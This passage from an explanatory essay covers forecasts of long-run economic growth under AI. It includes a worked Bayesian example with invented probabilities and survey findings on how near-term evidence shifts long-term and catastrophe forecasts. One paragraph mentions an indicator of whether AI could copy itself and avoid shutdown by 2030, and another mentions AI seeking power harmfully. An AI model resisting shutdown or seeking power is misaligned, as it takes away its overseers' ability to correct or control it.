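The forecasters disagree most about the 2050s and not at all about 2226. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is growth of 3.5% a year. If the world economy grew at that rate from 2030, it would reach the same limit in about 2208.

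A physical limit helps a forecaster only if it is real, growth is fast enough to reach it in time, and nothing moves it. Industry in space or steady improvements in energy efficiency would move it a long way. A physical limit also doesn't help predict who will govern or how people will live. For those questions, the only comparable endpoint is lock-in, and a forecaster who expects lock-in still has to predict which government or set of values will be in place when it happens, which depends on the events leading up to it.

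### Recent trends and theory

People who forecast a few years ahead usually extend recent trends, which is reasonable when little has time to change. Superforecasters in the survey cited past growth more than anything else. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth because the survey displayed the historical figures prominently.

Forecasters reach different answers depending on which trend they extend. Output per person in rich countries has grown steadily for more than a century, while AI's abilities have improved very quickly for a few years. Both trends can continue while AI does a small share of the work. If AI comes to do most of it, either growth speeds up or something, such as weak links, holds it back. Recent data can't show which will happen, so forecasters turn to theory.

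Projections of AI's economic effects can differ greatly. Karger and colleagues cite one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model in which AI makes the American economy 3.7% larger by 2075, and a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. At that rate, output would grow by 3.7% in less than three months. The first projection concerns generative AI, and the second assumes machines that can replace human workers, so both could be right.

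Basil Halperin co-wrote both the survey and the growth model in which output reaches a singularity within six years. These don't contradict each other, because the model's results depend on a set of assumptions, and the survey records what people expect after allowing for the chance that such assumptions are wrong. Fisher and Severini think the main lesson of recent economics is that the long-run effects of any general-purpose technology are deeply uncertain. That uncertainty is an equally good reason to distrust the exact dates in growth models and a confident forecast of 2.5%.

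### When a near-term result should change a long-term forecast

Evidence should change a forecast when it is much more likely under one theory than under its rival, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The following example uses invented probabilities. A forecaster gives a 20% chance to the fast view, that AI will raise growth above 10% a year within a few decades, and 80% to the slow view, that it won't. She then considers what she might learn by 2030.

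| Result by 2030 | Chance if the fast view is right | Chance if the slow view is right | Her new probability for the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-awaited AI model disappoints | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| AI surpasses people at most office tasks | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Productivity grows by over 4% a year for three years | 30% | 2% | 79% |
| Productivity does not grow that fast | 70% | 98% | 15% |

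For rapid productivity growth, the calculation is (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 0.06 ÷ 0.076, which is 79%. The office-task result would get far more news coverage than a productivity statistic, but it changes her estimate much less because people who expect slow diffusion also expect capable AI.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released the disappointing GPT-5 in 2025. They suggest that anyone persuaded by that release may not have understood their thesis, which is about how fast people adopt AI. A single model, whether weak or strong, is little evidence about the speed of adoption.

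Near-term evidence should change a forecast for 2226 only if the fast and slow views also predict different worlds by then. Suppose a forecaster thinks the economy has a 90% chance of being at least 500 times its present size in 2226 if the fast view is right, and a 10% chance if the slow view is right. Seeing rapid productivity growth would raise her overall forecast from 26% to 73%. But if she learned only that AI would arrive in 2030 instead of 2045, and expected growth of 30% a year either way, her forecast should hardly move.

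Real forecasts show the same effect. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the survey's questions to another panel, which included 54 economists. These economists gave rapid AI progress a median chance of 20%, twice the original economists' figure, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. These two forecasts are consistent, because adding ten percentage points to the chance of a scenario that raises growth by about one point adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. Their median for 2050 was higher, at 3.0%, though the two panels had different members.

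Near-term evidence did even less to settle the dispute about extinction and collapse. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that indicator would close only about 5% of the gap between forecasts of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

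The figure is so low mainly because sceptics think the result that would change their minds is very unlikely. In the productivity example, the forecaster has less than an 8% chance of seeing the result that would raise her probability to 79%. A typical sceptic gives a 1% chance that METR will find these abilities, and would become ten times as worried if it did. Only about a tenth of the risk she sees by 2100 therefore comes from scenarios where METR finds them by 2030. The rest comes from scenarios where it doesn't, so a negative finding in 2030 would barely reduce her worry.

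Concerned participants expected to learn most about the risk from progress in alignment research, while sceptics expected to learn most from new lethal technologies or AI that sought power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about it from AI's near-term economic effects. Three years of rapid productivity growth could therefore transform a forecast of wealth in 2226 but barely change the disagreement about whether humanity will survive until then.
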